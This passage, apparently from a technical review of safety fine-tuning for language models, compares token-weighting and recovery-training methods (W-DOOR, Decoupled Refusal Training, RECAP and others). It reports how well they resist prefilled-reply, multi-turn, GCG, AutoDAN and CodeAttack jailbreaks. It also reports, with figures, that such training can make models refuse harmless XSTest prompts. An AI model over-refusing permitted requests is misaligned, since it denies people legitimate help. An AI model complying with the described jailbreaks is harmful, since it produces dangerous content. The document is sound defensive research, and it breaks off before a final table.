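There is less evidence about where in a response the rules based on consequences select tokens. The critical tokens in the wrong maths solutions could come before or after the visible error, but Lin, Liang and colleagues measured their distance from the error rather than from the start of the response. Most of the tokens selected in Critical Token Fine-Tuning are numbers, which presumably occur throughout a worked solution. Such rules therefore plausibly select late tokens in mathematics, but this evidence doesn't show that they would in safety data.

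### What a dropped token still does

A weight of zero removes a token's own term from the loss, but the token stays in the text. Later kept tokens still have it as context, and their gradients pass back through the model's internal states at its position. The logic-puzzle experiments by Yang, Luo and colleagues showed that the dropped token's probability can also change, because all positions share the same parameters.

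Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated a token's role as a prediction target from its role as context. They write the pretraining loss with two versions of the same text, $c$ for the context and $y$ for the targets:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid c_{<i})$$

In ordinary training, the targets and the context contain the same tokens. Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens with wrong ones in the targets only, in the context only, or in both, and measured how much the loss on clean text increased. Some replacements were random, and others were predictable tokens, generated with a small language model to fit the preceding text.

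The predictable replacements did less damage than the random ones as targets but more damage as context. In several models, the loss differed by 0.06 to 0.09 for targets and by 0.04 to 0.07 for context. A random word is hard to learn to predict, but the model can apparently learn to disregard it when predicting later words. A wrong word that fits what came before is easy to predict and misleads the model about what comes next.

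They then used the exact positions of the predictable replacements to set the loss there to zero. This token selection had no errors, but it recovered none of the damage. GPT-2 ended up slightly worse than with the full loss, by 13% of the original damage, and SmolLM2, another small model, was practically unchanged. Part of the reason may be that the mask also removed a tenth of all training targets.

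Next they kept every loss term and added a learned marker to the model's input at the corrupted positions. The marker affects later predictions by identifying which context is unreliable. It recovered 39% of the damage on GPT-2 and 41% on SmolLM2. Both experiments used the same positions, so bad information about which tokens were corrupted can't explain why the mask failed.

These were pretraining runs on artificially corrupted text, and the size of the effect could be very different in safety fine-tuning. But the mechanism is the same whenever a loss mask leaves the masked text in the context. Suppose an SFT example contains a harmful passage followed by more harmful text, and a selection rule masks the first passage. The model no longer learns to write that passage, but the loss on the later tokens still trains it to continue with harmful text after such a passage. If a refusal follows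 the masked passage instead, the loss on the refusal trains the model to stop.

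## Weighting refusal tokens in safety training

W-DOOR, which weights the tokens of refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, is one of the few weighting methods with results on prefilled replies. A method by Bach and colleagues also makes prefilling much less effective, but it penalises vocabulary items at each position instead of weighting the tokens of a response.

### The W-DOOR loss

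Zhao et al. (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, address two weaknesses of DPO. The factor that scales a pair's gradient shrinks once the refusal and the harmful response are far enough apart, even if the refusal is still unlikely. DPO can also separate the two by lowering the harmful response's probability without raising the refusal's, which may fall too. Zhao et al. therefore use separate loss terms to train the model to refuse and to suppress harmful responses. They call the unweighted version DOOR (dual-objective optimisation for refusal), and W-DOOR adds token weights.

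The first term is SFT on a refusal $y^s$ that follows the opening tokens of a harmful answer $y^h$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y^s_t \mid x, y^h_{<k}, y^s_{<t}), \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y^s_t \mid x, y^h_{<k}, y^s_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^s_t \mid x, y^h_{<k}, y^s_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

The cut-off $k$ is random, so the refusal starts at varying depths. These examples are called augmented data. The safer model $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is a copy trained with DPO. The constant $\tau$, which is 5 in the main experiments, compresses the ratio. For example, a token 100 times as likely under the safer model gets a weight of 2.5, and a token half as likely gets 0.87.

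The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer. It uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), whose standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta r), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^h \mid x)}$$

Its gradient scales every harmful token's log-probability gradient by $2\sigma(\beta r)$. This factor starts at one and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, which keeps training from lowering the answer's probability without limit and damaging the model. With $\beta = 0.5$, the setting used here, the factor is below 0.0001 once $r$ reaches −20. As in DPO, a large enough change in the probability of the opening tokens can therefore leave almost no training signal for the tokens after them.

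The third term is ordinary SFT on general instructions, to retain the model's other skills. A separate setting, the safety loss ratio, balances this term against the two safety terms.

Zhao et al. trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It for ten epochs on 400 harmful requests and 400 examples from the Alpaca instruction data. Each harmful request was paired with a refusal generated by the original aligned model and a harmful answer generated by a jailbroken copy.

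### Where the weights put the gradient

In the next example, "I cannot help with that." follows "Sure, here is", and the probabilities are invented. The push is the L1 norm of the gradient with respect to the logits in the first training step, when the model still matches the reference.

| Token | Reference model | Safer model | Weight | Push, equal weights | Push, W-DOOR weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
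| I | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 5.02 |
| cannot | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| help | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| that | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| . | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

W-DOOR's weights raise the share of the gradient on "I" from 53% to 72% and lower the effective token count from 2.4 to 1.8. Within a refusal, W-DOOR therefore concentrates the gradient further when the safer model's largest gains are on the tokens that switch the reply to a refusal. The random cut-off places those tokens at different depths across the dataset, so any spreading over positions comes from the data.

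The weights also depend on the augmented data to be useful. Zhao et al. found that with this data, high weights fell on words such as "cannot" that turn a harmful reply into a refusal, along with some noise, while without it the weights mostly missed the meaningful words of the refusal. This is probably because the reference model has already had safety training, so it, like the safer model, predicts "cannot" well in an ordinary refusal. The two models' predictions can differ much more after a harmful opening.

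This evidence comes from example responses with the weights shown as shading, not from a count over the dataset. Zhao et al. report attack results without augmentation for SFT, DPO and DOOR but not for W-DOOR, so they don't show what effect the weights would have on plain refusals.

Using DPO to produce the weights is a slightly odd choice. In the same experiments, the DPO baseline gave refusal tokens after a harmful opening a lower average log-probability than the original model did. If the weighting model behaved like that baseline, the typical weight was below one. The formula doesn't hold the average weight constant, so W-DOOR may differ from DOOR partly in how strongly the refusal term counts relative to the other two terms.

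### What the weights add

Zhao et al. ran the prefilled-reply test on requests they had left out of training, taken from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe instructions. They prefilled between 3 and 25 harmful tokens and had GPT-4o-mini judge the continuations. The multi-turn test used conversations that work up to a harmful request over as many as ten turns. The table shows attack success rates.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: prefilled | Llama-3-8B: multi-turn | Gemma-2-2B: prefilled | Gemma-2-2B: multi-turn |
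|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 52.1% | 34.6% | 55.4% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 6.0% | 44.6% |
| SFT | 7.1% | 51.1% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 0.9% | 52.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% | 0.5% | 34.7% |

The SFT, DPO and DOOR rows all used augmented data, because the appendix charts use the plain names for versions with augmentation and label the versions without it. Zhao et al. describe their SFT baseline as equivalent to the earlier augmentation method of Qi and colleagues.

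On Llama, the success rate of prefilled attacks fell by 51.3 percentage points in total. SFT on augmented data accounts for 47.6 of those points, the harm penalty for 1.6 and the token weights for 2.1. The token weights removed 38% of the successes that remained under DOOR, but that is at most about six requests at any one prefill length, because no more than 270 SORRY-Bench requests were left for testing. On Gemma, the difference between DOOR and W-DOOR is about one request. The table gives a single figure for each method, with no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs.

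Changing the loss from DPO to SFT made far more difference than the token weights did, lowering Llama's rate by 13.9 points on the same augmented data.

With the weights, multi-turn attacks still succeeded in 42 of 94 conversations with Llama, down from 46 without them. Zhao et al. suggest that W-DOOR's advantage grows with the number of turns because its weights encourage refusal after longer harmful text. Only four of the Llama conversations had eight or more turns, too few to establish a trend. The gain from the weights was much larger on Gemma, at 17.8 points, and Zhao et al. don't explain why the two models differ so much.

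They also tested Llama with representation rerouting, which alters a model's hidden states when it processes harmful text. Multi-turn attacks succeeded against that model only 21.3% of the time, though prefilling attacks succeeded 33.8%. The model was publicly available and trained on different data, so this comparison is weak evidence about the losses themselves.

The weights did little against automated attacks that search for prompts that break the model. With GCG, which appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, the success rate on Llama was 9.3% for both DOOR and W-DOOR. With AutoDAN, which evolves more natural-sounding prompts, the weights lowered the rate from 9.5% to 8.8% on Llama but raised it from 1.5% to 2.0% on Gemma.

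W-DOOR's token weights may have helped to preserve other skills. Llama scored 57.7% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, before training, 56.5% after DOOR and 57.3% after W-DOOR. On Gemma, DOOR lowered the score by 3.2 points, and adding the weights recovered only 0.3 of them.

The exact form of the weights seems to matter little. On Gemma, Zhao et al. tried values of $\tau$ from 2 to 10. Across that range, the weight of a token 100 times as likely under the safer model falls from 10 to 1.6, yet robustness hardly changed. They also tried $w_t = \sigma(\gamma \log(\pi_{\text{safe}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$, with $\gamma$ as high as 100, and it did about as well. At $\gamma = 100$ this rule is close to token selection, because it gives a weight near one to nearly every token that is more likely under the safer model and near zero to nearly every other. All these variants compare two models, so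 the results don't show whether that comparison picks better tokens than chance would.

### Refusing harmless requests

Llama and Gemma each refused 44.0% of XSTest prompts after W-DOOR training and 40.7% after DOOR training. The original models had refused 40.9% and 42.2%, respectively. Zhao et al. present these figures as refusals of harmless requests and suggest that some augmented examples taught the models to refuse after harmless text. A harmful answer cut at a random point may leave only an innocent opening, such as an instruction to gather materials.

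The figures are doubtful. The appendix mentions 350 safe XSTest prompts, but the benchmark's 450 prompts comprise 250 safe ones and 200 unsafe ones included for contrast. *DOG-DPO* (2026), another paper on safety training, uses 250 safe prompts. Every rate in the results corresponds to a whole number of refusals out of 450, while several don't correspond to a whole number out of either 350 or 250. If Zhao et al. counted all 450 prompts, a model that refused every unsafe prompt and answered every safe one would score 44.4%. W-DOOR's 44.0% could then reflect better judgement, worse judgement or a mixture.

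*Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, found that W-DOOR raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 9% on Gemma-2-2B. W-DOOR therefore does seem to increase refusals of harmless requests, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the augmented data. The paper also reports that its own method was substantially more robust than W-DOOR to every attack tested, including refusal-direction ablation, which removes the part of a model's internal state associated with refusing.

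Zhao et al. found that over-refusal and the success of prefilled attacks both fell as W-DOOR training continued, and concluded that there is no clear trade-off between them. That conclusion depends on the same XSTest counts, and if those include unsafe prompts, a falling refusal rate isn't necessarily an improvement.

### How the distributions changed

Zhao et al. also plotted the per-position KL divergence over the first 20 tokens of their training data. DPO and NPO changed the model mainly at the first few tokens. The SFT-based methods changed it more, and more evenly over the 20 positions. W-DOOR produced the largest divergence. DPO's changes stayed concentrated at the first few tokens even with augmented data, so the choice of loss affected where the changes occurred.

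The appendix lists the instruction-tuned models as the base models, so these curves probably measure the change from an already aligned model, not from one without safety training. They also cover text the model had trained on, where a large change is easiest to produce.

The log-probabilities are more informative about safety. After a harmful opening, the SFT-based methods gave refusal tokens much higher probability than DPO did, which matches their better results on prefilled replies. W-DOOR's advantage over DOOR was mainly in the harmful text, where it lowered the probabilities of late tokens further. Zhao et al. attribute this to words that refusals and harmful answers share. Full SFT on a refusal pushes the probability of these words up, while the harm penalty pushes it down, and smaller weights on them would reduce the conflict. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test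 it by changing only the weights on shared words.

### Base-favoured tokens

Bach and colleagues start from the vocabulary instead of the response. At a given position, they compare the whole next-token distribution of the base model with that of the aligned model and collect the tokens that the base model prefers more strongly:

$$\mathcal{B}_t = \{\, v : \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\}$$

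They call these base-favoured tokens and treat them as signs that safety training is incomplete. The definition doesn't support that reading very well. Suppose that after a harmful request the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and the aligned model gives it 0.1. "Sure" is then base-favoured because safety training has worked. If training had left its probability at 0.8, it would not count as base-favoured.

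Both distributions add up to one, so any difference between them produces at least one base-favoured token. In harmful contexts, Bach and colleagues counted about 45 such tokens at the first few positions and 35 after position 15. They attribute the early ones to a conflict between the two models' preferences and the late ones to a lack of training, although the measurement is the same in both cases. The lower count could also mean that the models differ less later on.

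In practice, the method ranks tokens by the base model's logit minus the aligned model's and flags the top 100. It always flags 100 tokens, even where the two models nearly agree, and can include tokens that both models would almost never write. For example, if a token's probability drops from one in a billion to one in a trillion, its log-probability falls by 6.9, far more than the 2.1 for "Sure" in the example above.

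The tokens flagged most often were largely punctuation and formatting. For Llama-3-8B, the top three were a special end marker (117 occurrences), an opening bracket (72) and a line break (71). Quotation marks, dots, slashes and the start of a web address were also common. No openly harmful words appeared at the top of the list.

### The penalty and the teacher model

Bach and colleagues first tested the idea during generation, before changing any training. They subtracted $\alpha(z_{\text{base}} - z_{\text{aligned}})$ from the logit of each flagged token, where $z_{\text{base}}$ and $z_{\text{aligned}}$ are the token's logits in the base and aligned models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the success rate of four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most other benchmarks changed by about a point or less, though ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

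The result is striking because the intervention adds no new examples of refusal and only amplifies existing differences between the aligned model and the base model. Those differences must therefore favor safe responses even after a harmful opening, but be too small to change the output on their own. The KL curve, which rose to between 6 and 10 over the first twenty positions, is weaker evidence because the intervention is designed to push the model away from the base model.

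The method requires two models at every step of writing, so Bach and colleagues turned it into a training loss. If $M_t$ is the set of 100 flagged tokens at a position, the penalty there is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{completion}} = \lambda_{\text{reg}} \sum_{v \in M_t} z_\theta(v)^2$$

where $z_\theta(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ in the model under training, called the student. They compute it on 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, which gives the model training signal in harmful contexts. A further multiplier grows with the share of the vocabulary that is base-favoured. With their settings it ranges from 0.01 to 0.03, and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ is another 0.01, so the penalty adds only 0.002 to 0.006 to the gradient on a flagged logit of 10.

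Penalising the square of a flagged token's logit pulls the logit towards zero. If the other logits stay the same, a flagged token with a logit of 4 becomes less likely, but one with a logit of −4 becomes more likely.

The rest of the loss trains the student to match a teacher whose logits combine the two existing models:

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}}$$

Converted to probabilities, this gives

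$$\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v) \propto \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}\right)^{0.2}$$

The factor on the right has the same form as the W-DOOR weight with $\tau = 5$. W-DOOR uses it to scale the loss on one example token, while here it reshapes the whole distribution. If "I" and "Sure" are the only possible tokens, and the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 while the base model gives it 0.2, the teacher gives it 0.95. Late in a harmful reply, where the aligned model might give a refusal token 0.001 and the base model 0.0001, the teacher gives it only 0.0016.

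The student learns from this teacher on GSM8K problems, mainly to preserve its general skills. Bach and colleagues also credit the factor of 1.2 with improving robustness. They report no run with only the penalty or only the teacher, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### Results on four models

The main test used 384 harmful requests from AdvBench and prefilled each response with the full opening supplied for that request, typically a sentence introducing the harmful answer. Human evaluators rated the continuations from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

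| Model | Prefilled attack success before | After | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% | 73.0 | 72.7 |

These are large improvements with almost no change on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but they vary by model. The paper lists a 96–98% reduction across model families among its contributions, but only Llama-2 improved by that much. Prefilling still worked nearly half the time on Qwen-2.5.

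Bach and colleagues also compared their method with safety training on augmented data, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Prefilled attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time after training on augmented data and 0.5% after training with their method, a difference of about one reply out of 384. After further fine-tuning on harmless instructions, both models had a harmfulness score of 4.4%. Llama-2 was the least vulnerable of the four models to begin with, so a difference would be easier to detect on the other three, but there is no such comparison for them.

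In a separate experiment, Bach and colleagues repaired a model that ordinary fine-tuning had made less safe. Prefilled attacks succeeded 47.4% of the time against the original model, 78.4% after the fine-tuning, and 44.5% after the repair. Against these attacks, the repair therefore mostly restored the model's original shallow alignment.

Qwen-3's replies offer some evidence of real recovery. Before training, 9 of its 384 replies were safe and reasoned explicitly about safety, and after training 196 were. In one printed example, the reply is prefilled with an introduction to a guide on identity theft, and the model then reasons about how to respond and refuses. Bach and colleagues see this as an emerging ability to deliberate. But Qwen-3 already writes out its reasoning in normal use, so the training may instead have helped it resume a habit the prefill had interrupted. Another 125 replies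 were safe without such reasoning, and the totals don't show how many of those were refusals.

### What the flagged tokens say about signal decay

Bach and colleagues present these results as support for their theory that the training signal decays along a response. A direct test would give late positions more weight and leave everything else unchanged. Their penalty instead acts on vocabulary items within each position. It has no term that grows with depth, and its adaptive multiplier follows the number of base-favoured tokens, which was highest at the start.

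The penalty could work even if distance from the start has no effect on gradients. In SFT and DPO, the logit gradient on a harmful token with probability 0.99 has a norm of only 0.02 before any scaling, but the gradient of the squared-logit penalty depends on the logits. If all 100 flagged tokens at a position have a logit of 10, their gradients have a combined L1 norm of at least 0.2, however certain the model is of its next word. The method may therefore succeed by supplying a gradient where the model is confident, at any position in the response.

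Formatting tokens also suggest a more mundane explanation. Harmful answers are often numbered lists, and a model that avoids line breaks and brackets may have trouble continuing one. The model might then refuse, change the subject or write something incoherent, and human raters would count each of these as safe. The coherent refusals from Qwen-3 show that this disruption can't fully explain the results, but Bach and colleagues don't provide a similar breakdown for the other three models.

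Many of the flagged tokens may have little to do with safety, because instruction tuning changes how a model formats all its answers. Even in harmless contexts, the counts were about 30 at the start and 25 later on, roughly two thirds of the counts in harmful contexts. The analysis also compared the Llama-3.1 base model with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of model version.

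The appendix reports that base-favoured tokens became more frequent in all four models after training, which is a further problem for the idea of incomplete learning. Bach and colleagues take the increase as confirmation that the penalty works, which makes sense if the student now gives those tokens less probability. But if base-favoured tokens indicate unfinished safety training, the safer models appear less finished than the originals. The count makes more sense as a measure of how far a model has moved from its base.

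## Training recovery from harmful partial replies

Most of W-DOOR's robustness to prefilled replies came from training examples in which a refusal begins partway through a harmful answer. These examples change the contexts in which the model predicts tokens, which token weights can't do. The first token of a refusal is very unlikely after harmful text, so it produces a large gradient whether it comes at position 1 or position 100, even with every weight set to one.

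### Refusals that begin partway through

Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the harmful answer after $k$ tokens, put the refusal there and trained on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\bigr] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\bigr]$$

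The second term covers ordinary instructions $x'$ with answers $y'$ that the original model wrote, so that the model keeps its usual behaviour. The loss excludes the harmful tokens, which serve only as context. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. They set $k$ to zero half the time and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100.

The resulting text is incoherent because the refusal can interrupt a sentence. Ordinary safety data doesn't contain such examples because human writers would rarely produce them and models would rarely sample them.

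As in W-DOOR, the gradient within each example is concentrated on the first words of the refusal. It spreads over more token positions across the dataset only because the refusal starts at different depths in different examples. Half of the examples begin with the refusal, but Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model in this experiment, already refuses there, so their opening tokens add little gradient.

The training made the model much more robust to prefilling attacks, whose success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with 5 harmful tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. Attacks the training had not imitated also became less effective. The success rate of GCG, which optimises a suffix, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI, and that of attacks that vary the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The win rate on AlpacaEval dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The KL divergence from the base model rose at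 late positions of harmful answers, which in this case is consistent with the attack results.

All the prefills in that test were shorter than the 100 tokens covered in training. Zhang and colleagues took a Gemma-2-9B model trained with this method and tested it on prefills of 500 harmful tokens. It refused 47% to 61% of the time across four benchmarks, while the original model refused at most 1.3% of the time. If its training had the same 100-token limit, about half of the recovery behaviour extended to prefills five times as long as the longest in training.

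Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data reduced the augmented model's safety less than the original model's, but the augmented model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

### A refusal target at every position

With one cut per example, each example trains recovery at only one depth. Youliang Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, proposed Decoupled Refusal Training, which adds a target at every position of the harmful answer. They had noticed how rarely models refuse late. On 800 attack prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced refusal words within the first five tokens 478 times and after them only twice. Their loss is

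$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The first term resembles Qi and colleagues' augmentation, with $k$ drawn at random from the whole length of the harmful answer. The second trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next token after every prefix of that answer. A single forward pass over the harmful answer produces all these predictions, so the extra targets take little computation.

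Suppose the harmful answer has 200 tokens and "sorry" is very unlikely throughout. Each target has a logit norm of nearly 2, and the effective token count is about 200. Unlike inverse-norm weights on an ordinary refusal, these targets give an even gradient that trains the model to stop. The norms in the second term sum to about 400, compared with about 4 for a short refusal after a single cut. If both terms enter the loss as plain sums, the second will dominate early training.

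Yuan and colleagues trained on 3,000 harmful instructions and 60,000 ordinary ones. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-70B. The black-box attacks require only sending prompts, while the white-box attacks require access to the model itself. CodeAttack, one of the black-box attacks, disguises a harmful request as a programming task.

| Training | Four black-box attacks | Two white-box attacks | CodeAttack alone |
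|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 63.6% | 84.5% | 86.0% |
| Refusal after one random cut | 55.8% | 30.5% | 88.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 17.6% | 8.5% | 28.0% |
| Both terms | 11.8% | 3.0% | 21.5% |

Training the model to recover from a harmful reply cut at a single point did not help against CodeAttack, where the harm may become apparent only after the model has written part of the program. DPO on the same safety data didn't help either, so including harmful answers in the training data is not enough. With the every-position term, 22.3% of the model's responses contained refusal words after the thirtieth token. With both terms, the average helpfulness score fell slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4.

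The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the number of positions, because the second term also uses one fixed word instead of a full refusal and adds many more terms to the loss. That one word was still enough for most of the gain, presumably because the model could already continue a refusal once it had begun one. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on defending code-writing models against harmful fine-tuning, recommends examining both how refusals begin and how they continue.

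### Young's recovery penalty

Young derives a similar term from theory. Beyond the harm horizon, the point after which the harm score is settled, training on expected harm supplies no gradient. Young therefore adds a penalty for failing to recover:

$$\mu\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\bigl(1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \in R \mid y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

$Q$ is a distribution of harmful replies, $R$ is the set of tokens that begin a refusal, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The discount $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later positions count less. The product $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ therefore acts as a position-dependent token weight in harmful contexts.

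The penalty pulls the model towards refusing, and the KL penalty pulls it back towards the base model. For a fixed prefix beyond the harm horizon, Young solves for the best compromise exactly. It multiplies the base probability of every recovery token by $e^{\mu\gamma^{t-1}}$ and then rescales the distribution. If $p_0$ is the base model's recovery probability and $p^*$ the new one,

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}$$

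The penalty thus raises the log-odds of recovery by $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$. A base probability of 0.001 has log-odds of −6.91. With $\mu = 5$ and no discount, the log-odds rise to −1.91 at every position, and the recovery probability becomes 0.129. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the increase at position 20 is $5 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 0.68$, which gives a probability of about 0.002.

| Position | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.98$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
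|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 5 | 0.129 | 0.092 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.129 | 0.029 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.129 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

A discount therefore restores the concentration at the start that the penalty was meant to remove. The effect on a whole reply is larger than it appears in the table, because the model can recover at any token. If the base probability stays at 0.001, an undiscounted penalty gives a 94% chance of at least one recovery token in any twenty consecutive positions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the chance between positions 20 and 39 is under 3%, compared with 2% for the base model.

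A stronger penalty does little to offset the discount. In this example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the recovery probability drops below 1% after position 8. Doubling $\mu$ postpones that by fewer than seven positions.

Training a model to recover makes it diverge from the base model. With no discount, the KL divergence in the example is about 0.51 at each position, or 51 over a hundred positions. Young shows that for small $\mu$ the total beyond the harm horizon is of order $\mu^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and interprets this as a trade-off between the depth of alignment and the model's other abilities. But these figures measure divergence within harmful replies, where the model is supposed to change. The loss of ability depends on how much training on those replies also changes the model's behavior on ordinary text, through the parameters they share.

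Young's paper is theoretical and trains no models. Its exact solution assumes that the distribution after each prefix can change independently, which may not hold in a real network. It also assumes that the recovery penalty and the KL penalty give each prefix equal weight, but the objective draws harmful prefixes from $Q$ and computes the KL penalty on the model's own text. By an appendix's calculation, if a prefix is 100 times as common under $Q$ as in the model's own output, the increase in log-odds is 100 times as large. The discount could therefore matter much less than the table implies for harmful text that the model would almost never write.

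Gradient descent could also be slow to reach the solution. The penalty is linear in the recovery probability $p$, so for a single recovery token at the first position, the norm of the penalty's logit gradient is $2\mu p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.001$ and $\mu = 5$, that is about 0.01, while the ordinary loss $-\log p$ gives about 2. Dynamic fine-tuning has the same problem with unlikely tokens.

Decoupled Refusal Training avoids this by using the logarithm. Its second term is in effect a logarithmic version of Young's penalty, without a discount and with "sorry" as the only recovery token. But the loss has no KL penalty to balance that term, so training keeps pushing the probability of "sorry" towards 1 after every prefix, including those that don't yet contain anything harmful.

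### Harmful text later in the reply

In all of these methods, the partial reply is harmful from its first token. Lyu and colleagues tested whether the resulting protection also works when harmful text follows a safe beginning. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each on safety data from Qi and colleagues plus ordinary instructions. One was trained on plain refusals, another on refusals after harmful openings, and the third on refusals after harmful text at varied positions.

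The varied-position method resembles adversarial training, which looks for the inputs a model handles worst and trains on those. For each example, the method scores 32 positions in the reply by how much more likely the current model is to continue the harm than to restart a refusal. It then trains the model to refuse from the position with the worst score.

The table shows attack success rates by the amount of harmful text, averaged over three runs.

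| Training | Opening, 25 tokens | Opening, 100 tokens | Later in reply, 25 tokens | Later in reply, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| After harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| After harmful text at varied positions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The first row is a control that Qi and colleagues' experiment lacked. Further training on plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable to both attacks, so the gains in the other rows come from the new contexts rather than extra safety training.

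Training on harmful openings helped against harmful text later in the reply, but left nearly five times as many successful attacks there as at the opening. Training on varied positions largely closed that gap but did not help against harmful openings. The small difference in attack success at the opening, between 3.8% and 6.5%, could be chance, but on Gemma-2-9B, varied-position training did worse than training on openings at every opening length tested. At 25 tokens, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.1%. The varied positions are spread over the whole refusal, so few of them fall at the very beginning. After a safe beginning, the model also has its own earlier refusal to return to, which may make recovery easier.

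Both recovery methods are also vulnerable to longer harmful openings. Training always used 50 harmful tokens, and about a fifth of attacks with a 100-token opening succeeded against each method. The fixed length also makes the openings baseline narrower than the original recipe of Qi and colleagues, which varied the length from example to example, and this may explain part of the baseline's weakness. The main comparison has no version that picks positions at random, so it can't separate the benefit of varying the position from that of choosing the worst one.

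Lyu and colleagues present their method as a first implementation rather than a finished defence. It reduced the GCG attack's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 HarmBench requests, but for that attack they compared it only with the original model.

In a related check, Youliang Yuan and colleagues tested their own model with replies that began by apologising and then offered to help anyway. The model stayed safe on every request. They used only one fixed wording, so the result is weak evidence about other safe beginnings.

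### Refusing harmless requests

Training a model to refuse in more contexts can also make it refuse harmless requests more often. After Decoupled Refusal Training, Llama-3-70B unnecessarily refused 64.0% of XSTest prompts, up from 18.8%. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 XSTest samples to the training data, over-refusal on the remaining prompts fell to 18.0%, while average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. This is a good tradeoff, but the added samples came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, so the improvement may not carry over to other borderline requests.

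*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless cues in refused requests. A model learns to associate refusal with both the harmful and harmless wording, then refuses other requests that contain only the harmless wording. Recovery training can create more of these cues, because the partial reply becomes part of the context and may still be harmless, as Zhao et al. suspected in W-DOOR. Decoupled Refusal Training seems especially prone to this, since it sets "sorry" as the target from the first token of every harmful answer.

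Recovery training doesn't always increase over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues' Gemma model refused 12.8% of harmless XSTest prompts after the training, compared with 14.0% for the original model.

A more direct remedy is to train models to recover from both unsafe and overcautious reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RECAP, a reinforcement learning method for models that write out their reasoning before answering. RECAP begins the reasoning for some harmful requests with unsafe text and the reasoning for some harmless requests with overcautious text. The model continues from there, and the reward depends only on its final answer, so it has to abandon the reasoning it was given to earn a high reward. The loss covers only the text the model writes after the inserted reasoning.

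This also supplies the harmful prefixes that an aligned model rarely writes during ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The baseline uses the same training data and reinforcement learning, but no inserted reasoning.

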